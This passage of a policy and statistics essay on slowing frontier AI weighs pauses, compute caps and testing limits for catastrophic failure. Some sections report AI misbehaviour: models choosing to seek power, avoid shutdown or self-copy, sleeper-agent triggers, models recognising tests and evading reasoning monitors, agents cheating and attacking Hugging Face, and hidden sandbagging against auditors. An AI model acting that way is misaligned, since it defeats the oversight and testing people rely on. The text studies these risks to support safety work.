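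Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced *AI 2027*, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even if AI does much of the research. He thinks a slowdown of many years would probably need an international agreement, because America's lead over China is far shorter. His group favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating. If the talks failed, it would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

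Some of this disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable. A year of work might cut the chance of disaster from 20% to 10%, which would be a large reduction but would still leave a substantial risk. The disagreement is also about how far the risks can be reduced, because Amodei believes that the right choices can make them very small.

### How much time would the current proposals buy?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would include a 60- to 90-day wait between developing a significantly more capable model and using it to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks for its next model.

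The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect of these measures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) adds an estimate for a stricter measure, which would let companies use at most 15% of their computing power for research that makes AI more capable.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
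| 60-to-90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

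Only the cap reaches the lower end of the year or two that Amodei wants. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) make the same criticism of his waiting period. They ran the AI Futures Project's model themselves and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

A waiting period has a limited effect because researchers keep working with the best model they are allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. If time horizons double every four months, a model two months older has a horizon about 30% shorter. The wait matters more as progress speeds up. If horizons doubled every month, the older model's horizon would be only a quarter as long. This helps explain why the later milestones slip by more than the waiting period.

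Postponing one pretraining run does even less, because other research continues and may give the company better methods by the time the run starts. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the resulting delay. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could lose its lead by waiting six weeks and still hardly change when the first dangerous system arrives, especially if another company builds it. Postponing the run may also help safety more than the added days suggest, because Anthropic meant to use the time to improve the AI model's alignment and the security of its weights.

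Outsiders can't easily tell how real such a pause is. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public.

Larsen and Dean would make such claims easier to check. Each company would log every job run on its chips, classify it as capability research or something else, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. Classification is the hard part because some safety research also makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean would count all such research towards the cap.

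In their example, a company starts by using 64% of its computing power for capability research and 19% for serving customers, so capping capability research at 15% would cut it by about three-quarters. The freed chips would go to customers and safety work. In a version that cuts capability research to about 20%, the customers' share rises to 51%, or 2.7 times as much. If use grew in proportion, the failure rate would have to fall by 63% to keep total failures steady. This kind of slowdown might therefore lead to more wrong refunds but delay the most dangerous systems. That is probably a good trade, because a shop can recover from a wrong refund.

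All these estimates are uncertain. The AI Futures Project's figures for waiting periods are medians from wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. Gould and Bostock used the forecasting model behind these figures, so their result is not an independent check. Larsen and Dean have little confidence in the details of their proposal and think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to agree on something more durable.

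### Could companies limit capability instead?

Besides a waiting period, another way to slow development is to limit how capable AI may become before safeguards catch up. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

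Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests how to measure progress towards such limits. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^L, where L is the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A lower loss, L, means better predictions, which Pachocki regards as the main source of modern AI's intelligence. He also published OpenAI's own figures, although they help competitors see where the company stands.

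Perplexity has an advantage over counting chips because it falls whenever a model predicts better, however its developer achieved this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who points out that much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on chips would miss those gains.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures too and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three problems with using loss as a limit: it misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

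The last problem, and the most serious for safety, is that developers measure loss after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, so a company that had reached its limit could keep making the model more capable through reinforcement learning. During that stage, OpenAI's o3 became more sensitive to what its graders would reward. A limit on loss alone could encourage the kind of training that seems to produce reward seeking. Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements alongside loss, and limits on those might prevent this.

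*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's essay, dismisses the whole proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes too far, because a requirement to show adequate safeguards could stop a company for years if strictly enforced. But a limit that can be moved this way is only as strong as the test of whether the safeguards are adequate. The AI Futures Project prefers caps on computing power for now, partly because they don't depend on judging the quality of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough).

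### What can governments do now?

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that the government could make American companies slow down immediately, with almost no preparation. They suggest four options:

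- Pause all improvement of the most advanced models for a while, for instance by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Require companies to use at least 70% of it for customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results they publish, which would leave at most 5% for everything else.
- Let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
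- Have independent assessors estimate the risk from each company, and set a legal maximum.

The last is their ideal, but they warn that it would be hard to carry out well because estimates of risk are subjective. Such a rule might also permit a lot of risk. Their example of a maximum is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, and a company that stayed at that limit would have an 11% chance of causing one within a year and a 45% chance within five years.

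The US government has shown that it can keep a model off the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on July 1. According to an analysis published in Lawfare in October, the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although a June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. But blocking a release does little to slow AI research inside a company. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training and internal use too.

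Governments also have some control over hardware. Carlsmith notes that the most advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as the Dutch equipment maker ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and that training data centres are large and conspicuous. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes three bills, including one on chip security, that Amodei supports as part of his answer to worries about China.

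International agreement is harder than domestic regulation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications. Carlsmith worries that it would be hard to resume development under such a treaty. To show that its next model was safe, the United States might have to reveal its most valuable methods to inspectors who could pass them to China, and China would have the same worry. A domestic regulator can approve a company's plans without giving them to its competitors. So far the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is much easier to agree on than a halt.

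### Why companies rarely slow down alone

A company that slows down alone gains only as much time as its lead over competitors. According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models and are even closer to one another. Once its lead is gone, the company must speed up again or leave the most advanced AI to others.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", on the grounds that it warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision.

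Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which rivals have a reason to copy a leading company's good practices when those practices attract staff. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that the company's success also draws its rivals into racing towards superintelligence, and that its best practices are still far from adequate.

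The February decision is a reason to doubt that voluntary pacing will last. Anthropic chose its 14-day waiting period and could drop it as it dropped its earlier commitments. The period is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants for everyone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the waiting period. The rise suggests that investors didn't expect the new measures to be ruinous, though a share price can move for many reasons. Amodei is asking for a law that applies to every American company, which would remove much of the commercial penalty for caution.

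### Will rivals stop?

The most common objection to slowing down is that others will carry on. Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. A rival could catch up with fewer chips than the leader, since better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for the same work. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in 27 months, and one with a hundredth could in 53 months.

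A ban on building large data centres wouldn't prevent progress in algorithms, because governments find that research much harder to detect. Progress would probably slow during a pause if fewer people worked on AI and had less computing power for experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but that holding them back for decades would be much harder.

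An American slowdown might also slow China. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. The US lead might therefore shrink more slowly than it would if China's pace stayed the same.

Carlsmith also questions the assumption that each country will race whatever the other does. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50% risk of human extinction, and the risk is 60% if its rival builds it first. If both hold back, the risk falls to 10%. A country that expects its rival to race has good reason to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. Holding back is then better if the country values a world shared with its rival at more than 56% of a world it leads alone (0.5 ÷ 0.9).

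When two rival governments are deciding whether to slow AI development, each one's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and a government that assumes its rival will cheat may provoke the race it fears. This holds only if both governments believe in the danger, because one that doesn't would see no reason to hold back. A country also needs a way to check that its rival has stopped, which is difficult when research on algorithms can be done in secret.

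### What else would be lost

The greatest harm from slowing AI development could be the delay to its benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent even one in ten of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean six million more deaths.

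A slowdown could also mean learning less from experience. Researchers learned how agents cooperate to cheat by watching agents that could do it, and Amodei's criticism of a 2023 pause applies to any pause that starts before the models resemble the dangerous ones. Companies that stopped releasing products would also see fewer of the small failures that warn of larger ones. This objection is stronger against halting everything than against limiting capability research. The research organisation Forethought argues for restricting mainly AI's ability to do AI research, while encouraging its most helpful uses.

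A slowdown might be hard to end or to repeat. Governments might demand a formal proof of safety before lifting restrictions and never get one, while researchers and investors moved on to other work. If governments handled the slowdown badly, the public might turn against all further restrictions, including more useful ones. Chips and ideas could also accumulate during a pause, leading to a sudden burst of progress afterward that society had not prepared for.

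Carlsmith's greatest concern is that slowing AI development could concentrate power. Enforcing a worldwide limit might require intrusive surveillance, or a single project or country that controls the most advanced AI. A government could use either to dominate its citizens or other countries. An ordinary national regulator poses less of this danger, because it can approve AI systems without owning any. Racing ahead could also concentrate power in whichever company or government wins, so this concern is a reason to prefer some forms of slowdown over others, but it does not settle whether to slow down.

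### How long a delay would be worth its cost?

In a 2026 paper, which Carlsmith summarises and answers, the philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed these benefits against the risk. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, and assumes that safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen and improve their lives. During each year of delay, some of them would die before they could benefit. On these assumptions, a delay is worthwhile only while it cuts the risk of death from superintelligence faster than people are dying of other causes.

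So the speed of safety progress matters more than the size of the risk. Even if superintelligence had a 99% chance of killing everyone, these people would gain nothing by waiting if the risk never fell. Bostrom concludes that once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe, a delay of at most a few years is generally best, and a decade or more is generally too long.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on the assumptions. Let P(t) be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if developers wait t years to build it, and m the yearly risk of dying of something else first. The chance of surviving to enjoy safe superintelligence is:

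(1 − P(t)) × e^(−mt)

The best length of delay depends on how much waiting reduces the risk from superintelligence and on the other risks people face while they wait. Bostrom puts the yearly risk of death during the wait at 2.5%, assuming that people have about 40 years left on average. Carlsmith thinks that is too high, because 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is only 0.75%. For anyone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future, he suggests instead using the yearly risk that something other than AI destroys civilisation, which he puts at about 0.1%.

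| Yearly background risk | Best delay if the AI risk halves every 2 years | Best delay if it halves every 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom, individual deaths) | 3 years | None |
| 0.75% (Carlsmith, individual deaths) | 6 years | 3 years |
| 0.1% (Carlsmith, end of civilisation) | 12 years | 57 years |

If safety work progresses more slowly, the best delay is shorter for people who want to live to see AI's benefits, but much longer for those who care mainly about whether humanity survives. Two people could therefore agree on every technical forecast and still disagree about whether to wait. Carlsmith considers leaving out future generations a glaring moral omission, and expects that a wise and well-coordinated world would delay for several years.

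The calculation also assumes that a delay works perfectly and that safe superintelligence removes every other danger. A pause that let less careful developers catch up would reduce the risk more slowly, or even raise it. The background risk could also grow during the delay if existing AI helped people make biological weapons. But existing AI might help cure diseases in the meantime, which would make waiting less harmful.

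### Deciding before the evidence is clear

Governments have to choose when to act without knowing how fast the risk is falling or when the danger will arrive, so they can act too early or too late. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." If Amodei is right about 2023, a pause then would have been too early. The attack on Hugging Face shows the danger of waiting, because it followed warning signs that OpenAI did not act on in time.

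One way to ease the dilemma is to prepare now and slow down only if evidence of danger grows. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes specifying in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, policy would encourage it to move computing power and staff from that research to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* takes a similar approach. It cautions that slowing down might do more harm than good, especially if governments regulate badly, and favours preparations that cost little even if the danger never appears.

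Preparing early also has drawbacks, but it can shorten the delay once a cap on capability research is needed. Suppose the cap takes six months to set up, and dangerous automation arrives three months after the first clear evidence of it. A government that waited for that evidence to start would be three months late. One that had already made companies keep audited records of their computing power might be able to impose the cap within weeks, provided that someone recognised the evidence when it appeared.

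## How much testing would show that catastrophic failures are rare enough?

No practical amount of testing could show by itself that catastrophic failures are rare enough. A developer can show fairly cheaply that a model fails less than once in a million tasks of a given kind. But people give the most popular models billions of tasks, and a single catastrophe would be too many. Aircraft engineers faced the same problem with flight software more than 30 years ago, and they rely heavily on other kinds of evidence.

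### The rule of three

Suppose the online shop tests its agent on n refunds, and the agent has the same small chance p of a disastrous mistake on each one. The chance that all n refunds go well is (1 − p)^n. The shop wants the highest value of p that still fits a clean test. By convention, this is the value at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

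p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 refunds without a disastrous mistake, the shop can be 95% confident that the agent makes one in fewer than 1 in 1,000 refunds. If the agent makes one disastrous mistake during the test, the shop needs about 58% more refunds to support the same claim.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use the rule to estimate how high the risk of a side effect could be when it never appeared in their trials. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a stroke, the true risk could still be as high as one in 500.

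To show that a model fails less than once in a million tasks, a developer needs 3 million test runs without a failure. If each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users gave that model one task a week, there could still be nearly 1,200 failures a week. Showing that there would be less than one a week would take 3.6 billion test runs without a failure.

The standard for catastrophes has to be much stricter. Suppose people give a model N tasks a year, and society will accept a 1% yearly chance that any of them ends in catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe per task must then be below 0.01/N. By the rule of three, the developer would have to test the model on 300 × N tasks without a catastrophe to show this. That is 300 years' worth of use, or about 19 trillion tasks at OpenAI's scale.

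Most of those tasks, such as refunds, couldn't cause a catastrophe, so a developer could concentrate its testing on the ones that could. If a model did 100,000 tasks a year with access to its developer's security controls, 30 million test runs without a catastrophic failure would be enough. Running that many tests might be feasible, but building 30 million realistic copies of the situation would be harder.

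### What aircraft engineers found

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows why aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft whose flight controls just met the target would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many other critical systems that could fail.

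*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

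A clean record alone is also weak evidence about the future. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for an observer with no other knowledge, a system that has run for a time T without failing has a T/(T + t) chance of running for a further time t without failing, so there is only a 50% chance that it lasts as long again. By this formula, four years without an AI catastrophe since ChatGPT's release would support only even odds of another four. People with good reasons to think the risk is low can be more confident, but most of their confidence comes from those reasons and not from the record.

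Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testers tend to find common faults early, and the rare ones remain. In another study, of large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also add a new fault that is worse than the old one.

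Engineers also can't multiply the failure rates of several safeguards unless the safeguards fail independently. Suppose an AI agent attempts something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, and a monitor misses one dangerous action in 1,000. A dangerous action would get through once in 10 million tasks if the two fail independently, but it could happen as often as once in 10,000 if the monitor fails to recognize the same dangers as the agent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Proving that safeguards are independent enough would take as much testing as proving that the whole system is safe.

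### Faster tests and the problem of judging them

AI developers can test some systems more quickly than aircraft engineers can test a flight computer. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested fast. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could test it to aviation's standard in about 16 months. A refund agent is more like these systems than like a flight computer, because the shop can simulate thousands of refunds at once.

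Littlewood and Strigini wrote in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that cheap computing had already made far more extensive testing feasible. Doubts about the test itself then became more important, such as whether the program that judged the results could be trusted.

Researchers who test AI agents often use another language model as the judge. If the judge detects only a share d of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean test rises from 3/n to 3/(d × n), so a judge that misses half of all failures doubles the limit. If the judge never detects a certain kind of failure, such as subtle sabotage of code, a clean test sets no limit on that kind. The same concern arises in medicine, where *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a trial found no harm to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, as well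 as how many patients they studied and for how long.

### How far would a driverless car have to drive?

Driverless cars have a less demanding safety target than aircraft, but testing still can't show that they meet it before release. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no deadlier, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

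This assumes that the cars cause no deaths. If they caused deaths at the same rate as human drivers, the company would need about 8.8 billion miles to measure that rate to within 20%, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Measuring a lower rate that precisely would take even longer, because deaths would be rarer.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others based their estimates of billions of miles on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact form of the rule of three.

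Waymo has collected evidence on this scale, with 271.3 million driverless miles, but it did so by carrying passengers and reached that total years after its service began. This worked because a driverless car that is less safe than expected harms a few people at a time, and the company can take it off the road. A developer can't use the same method to learn whether its model causes catastrophes.

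### What certifiers rely on besides testing

Certifiers approve aircraft software without proof that it meets the one-in-a-billion target. Littlewood and Strigini quote the industry's guidance, which sets no numerical limit on software errors because no available method could measure them with enough confidence. Manufacturers must instead follow and document good engineering practice. The two researchers considered this inadequate, and in 2011 they complained that there was still little hard evidence of how much those practices reduce failures.

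The design of the whole aircraft also provides protection. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told manufacturers in *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) to assume that more failures could follow the first on the same flight, unless the combination was extremely improbable. It recommended several design principles, including backup systems, and warned that using only one was seldom enough. Its current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), also covers single causes that could disable several systems at once.

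Another approach is to design systems that don't need such reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidance for nuclear power stations, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. A developer could support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands with 30,000 failure-free runs.

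The online shop can copy this approach. If its payment software refuses every refund above $50, the agent can't issue a $5,000 refund, however badly it behaves. A programmer can check that rule by reading a few lines of code. A model that helps run its developer's research is harder to contain this way, because the work requires broad access and no simple rule separates good code from sabotage.

AI also lacks much of what makes good engineering practice persuasive evidence of safety in aviation. Aircraft designers keep critical parts simple, change trusted designs in small steps, and can build parts to withstand more stress than they will meet in service. Nobody writes a language model's behaviour line by line, and developers have no measure of stress that would let them test a model at double the normal load and conclude that it is safe at the normal load.

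### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

The rule of three uses only whether the model failed on each run. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, gets more information from each run by measuring how close the model came to failing.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. The researchers call the chance of this the prompt's elicitation probability. They can often calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the harmful answer to appear. Their method has three steps:

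1. Measure the elicitation probability of every prompt in a test set, for example 1,000 of them.
2. Take the ten highest and fit a curve to them. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests what shape the curve should have.
3. Extend the curve to the number of prompts that the model will receive in use.

If Q(n) is the elicitation probability of the worst prompt among n, the curve is:

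−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

The constants C and k come from the test. Because they are fixed, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −ln Q by the same factor, which is 1.5 in the table's invented example. The developer measures the first two rows and forecasts the rest.

| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst prompt gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
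| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly see no harmful answers, but the forecast would still be that some prompts in wider use would be much more dangerous.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of models and test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Some very large misses raised the average error to about fiftyfold.

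They also forecast whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, depending on the instructions a business had given it. In the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had made the bad choice more likely than not, the forecasts of that choice's highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model's answers may not match what it does as an agent.

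Forecasts accurate to within a factor of ten would be very useful for deciding which weaknesses to fix before release, but they can't replace a proof of safety because they don't include a margin of error. The researchers also never forecast more than about 1,000 times beyond their test set, while going from 1,000 prompts to 1.2 billion uses means extending the curve by a factor of more than a million. They expect the method to keep working at larger scales, but checking this would require a test set of billions of prompts.

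The method also assumes that people will use the model as the testers did. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past use or from a small trial release. That helps with ordinary customers, but attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail, and users find new uses for a model as they learn what it can do.

### Triggers that never appear in the tests

Both methods measure failures only in the kinds of situations the tests include. If a sleeper agent's trigger phrase appears in one message in 100,000, the shop would have to test about 300,000 real messages for a 95% chance of including it at least once. If only the attacker knows the phrase, a billion clean runs would be no better evidence about the backdoor than a thousand.

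Forecasting from near misses wouldn't help much either. It works when prompts range gradually from harmless to dangerous, so that the worst prompts in a small test resemble the even worse ones to come. But with a well-made trigger, the chance of bad behaviour may be close to zero for every prompt that lacks the exact phrase. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same difficulty in ordinary software, where failures come from specific, unexpected combinations of events rather than too much of some measurable stress.

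Tests can leave out a situation even when no attacker is involved. For example, tests that never appear to give a model control of its developer's training systems can't show whether it would misuse that control. Evidence about these cases has to come from examining the model's internals or searching for triggers, and these methods have their own error rates.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is informative only if the model behaves in it as it would in real use, and models increasingly seem able to tell tests from real use. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had already treated a prompt about its grader's preferences as a test.

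If a model always behaves well in the tests it recognises and behaves normally in the rest, only the tests it doesn't recognise count as evidence. If it recognises a share a of the n tests, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes 3/((1 − a) × n). Recognising 5% of tests would raise the limit by only about 5%, but recognising 90% would raise it tenfold. If the model recognised every test, the results would provide no evidence about its failure rate.

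Averages probably understate the problem for catastrophic behaviour, because a model could recognise few tests overall but most of the tests for catastrophic behaviour. A simulated refund request can look exactly like a real one, since it needs only a plausible order and complaint. But a test of whether a model would seize its developer's servers has to give it an unusual opportunity to do so, which may itself look suspicious.

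Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were taking a benchmark. Test results can therefore overstate or understate the risk of failure. Realistic tests based on records of past use would reduce the uncertainty, but to test an agent, the developer also has to imitate every website and tool it might use.

### New models and old evidence

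A developer that has completed millions of runs without a failure can't assume the result holds for its next model. Pan and colleagues want each reliability claim to list the changes that would require new evidence. If a system learns from experience and changes itself, they would treat every lasting change as a new version to test again. The evidence for such a system could start to go out of date as soon as people began using the system.

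Some of the old evidence still applies to a new model. The $50 limit in the shop's payment software works the same way whichever model runs the agent, and the old test tasks remain useful if the new model hasn't trained on them. It is much less clear how far one model's clean record applies to its successor. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

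They also calculate how much to trust a developer's record across products. An observer who has seen n successes in n attempts, and knows nothing else, should give the next attempt a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. After ten safe models, the chance that the eleventh is also safe would be 11/12, or about 92%. This estimate is too optimistic if the eleventh is much more capable than the others.

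Release schedules therefore limit how much testing a developer can do. GPT-6.2 arrived only about two months after AISI's findings about GPT-6 Astra. If a developer can run 100,000 realistic tests a day and replaces its model every 90 days, it can complete at most 9 million tests on each model. If every test passed, that would show a failure rate below one in 3 million, which would still allow up to 400 failures a week at 1.2 billion uses a week.

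Slower releases would strengthen this evidence only modestly. If the developer spent Amodei's proposed 60- to 90-day waiting period on further tests, it could show that the failure rate is below one in 5 or 6 million. The extra months would probably be more useful for deliberately searching for dangerous behaviour, since one well-chosen test can expose a failure that millions of ordinary runs would miss.

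## Which measures would show that progress is adequate?

No single measure can show that AI is becoming safe enough, since even millions of clean test runs can't rule out a catastrophe. Developers and governments have to combine several weaker measures, and so far the results are mixed. Some failure rates are falling quickly, but when outside reviewers agreed in October 2026 that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, their main reason was that the models weren't yet capable of doing enormous harm.

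### What a good measure has to do

Suppose the online shop's owner wants to know whether the refund agent is getting safer. A useful measure would have four properties:

- It tracks harm in use. The owner loses money on real refunds, and those losses can grow while the agent's test scores improve.
- It resists gaming. A developer that trains the agent on the test questions will raise its score without making it any better with customers.
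- It separates safety from capability. An agent that learns to handle more kinds of complaint isn't necessarily less likely to cheat.
- It gives early warning. The shop's yearly accounts are accurate, but they arrive after the money has gone.

It is hard to get all four at once. Incident counts reflect real harm but are available only after it has happened. Laboratory tests give earlier results but are easier to game.

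Many of the field's own measures lacked the third property. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) found that, across dozens of models, scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked both general capability and the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. If a benchmark's correlation with capability is 0.9, for example, capability accounts for 81% (0.9²) of the variance in models' scores. The researchers want safety research to aim at goals that experiments can separate from general capability.

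A correlation with capability doesn't make a measure worthless, since a more capable agent does misread fewer orders. But it isn't necessarily better aligned.

Some later measures, such as the Princeton team's consistency score and AISI's rate of cheating, do better because they don't simply track capability. But tests can also become too easy as models improve. A commentary called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to register further progress or give early warning.

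### Failure rates on tests that change

The most direct measure is how often agents fail on a private test, compared with the growth in their use. If use grows as fast as Google's API traffic, the failure rate has to fall by 78% a year to offset that growth, or by 89% if the average failure also does twice as much harm.

To offset the growth in traffic alone, Claude Opus 5's successor would have had to cheat in fewer than 3.1% of runs on Gray Swan's test, but it cheated in 4.1%. A tester would need roughly 650 independent runs to be confident that a model with a true cheating rate of 2% was below the 3.1% threshold.

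The questions have to change to resist gaming, but a new set may be harder or easier than the old one, so testers should run the old model on the new questions too. Suppose last year's model cheats in 10% of runs on last year's questions and the new model cheats in 2%, a fall of 80%. On new questions, the old model cheats in 12% of runs and the new one in 6%, a fall of 50%. The difference suggests that the new model learned the old test, so only the 50% fall should count as progress.

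Progress would be adequate if the failure rate on new test questions fell faster than use and the severity of failures grew, for several years in a row, even at the pessimistic end of the margin of error. This would be good evidence about common failures, but little evidence about failures set off by a hidden trigger or about a model that recognised that it was being tested.

### Blind audits

Auditors search for hidden aims that failure rates miss, and the value of a clean audit depends on the auditors' track record. Suppose there is a 10% chance before the audit that a model hides a dangerous aim. If the auditors find half of all such aims and never flag a harmless model, a clean result lowers the chance to 5.3%. If they find 90% and wrongly flag 10% of harmless models, a clean result lowers the chance to 1.2%.

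Auditors have done well at detecting models that sabotaged work without trying to hide it, and badly at detecting models that deliberately underperformed and hid it well, but each of those exercises had only five models. To show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten hidden aims, auditors would have to catch about 30 in a row. They would also need to test about 30 harmless models to show that they rarely raise false alarms.

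Builders would have to put in at least as much effort each year as the year before, since otherwise the auditors' record could improve just because their opponents had become easier. Even a perfect record would show only that auditors can find aims that builders planted.

### Forecasts checked against incidents

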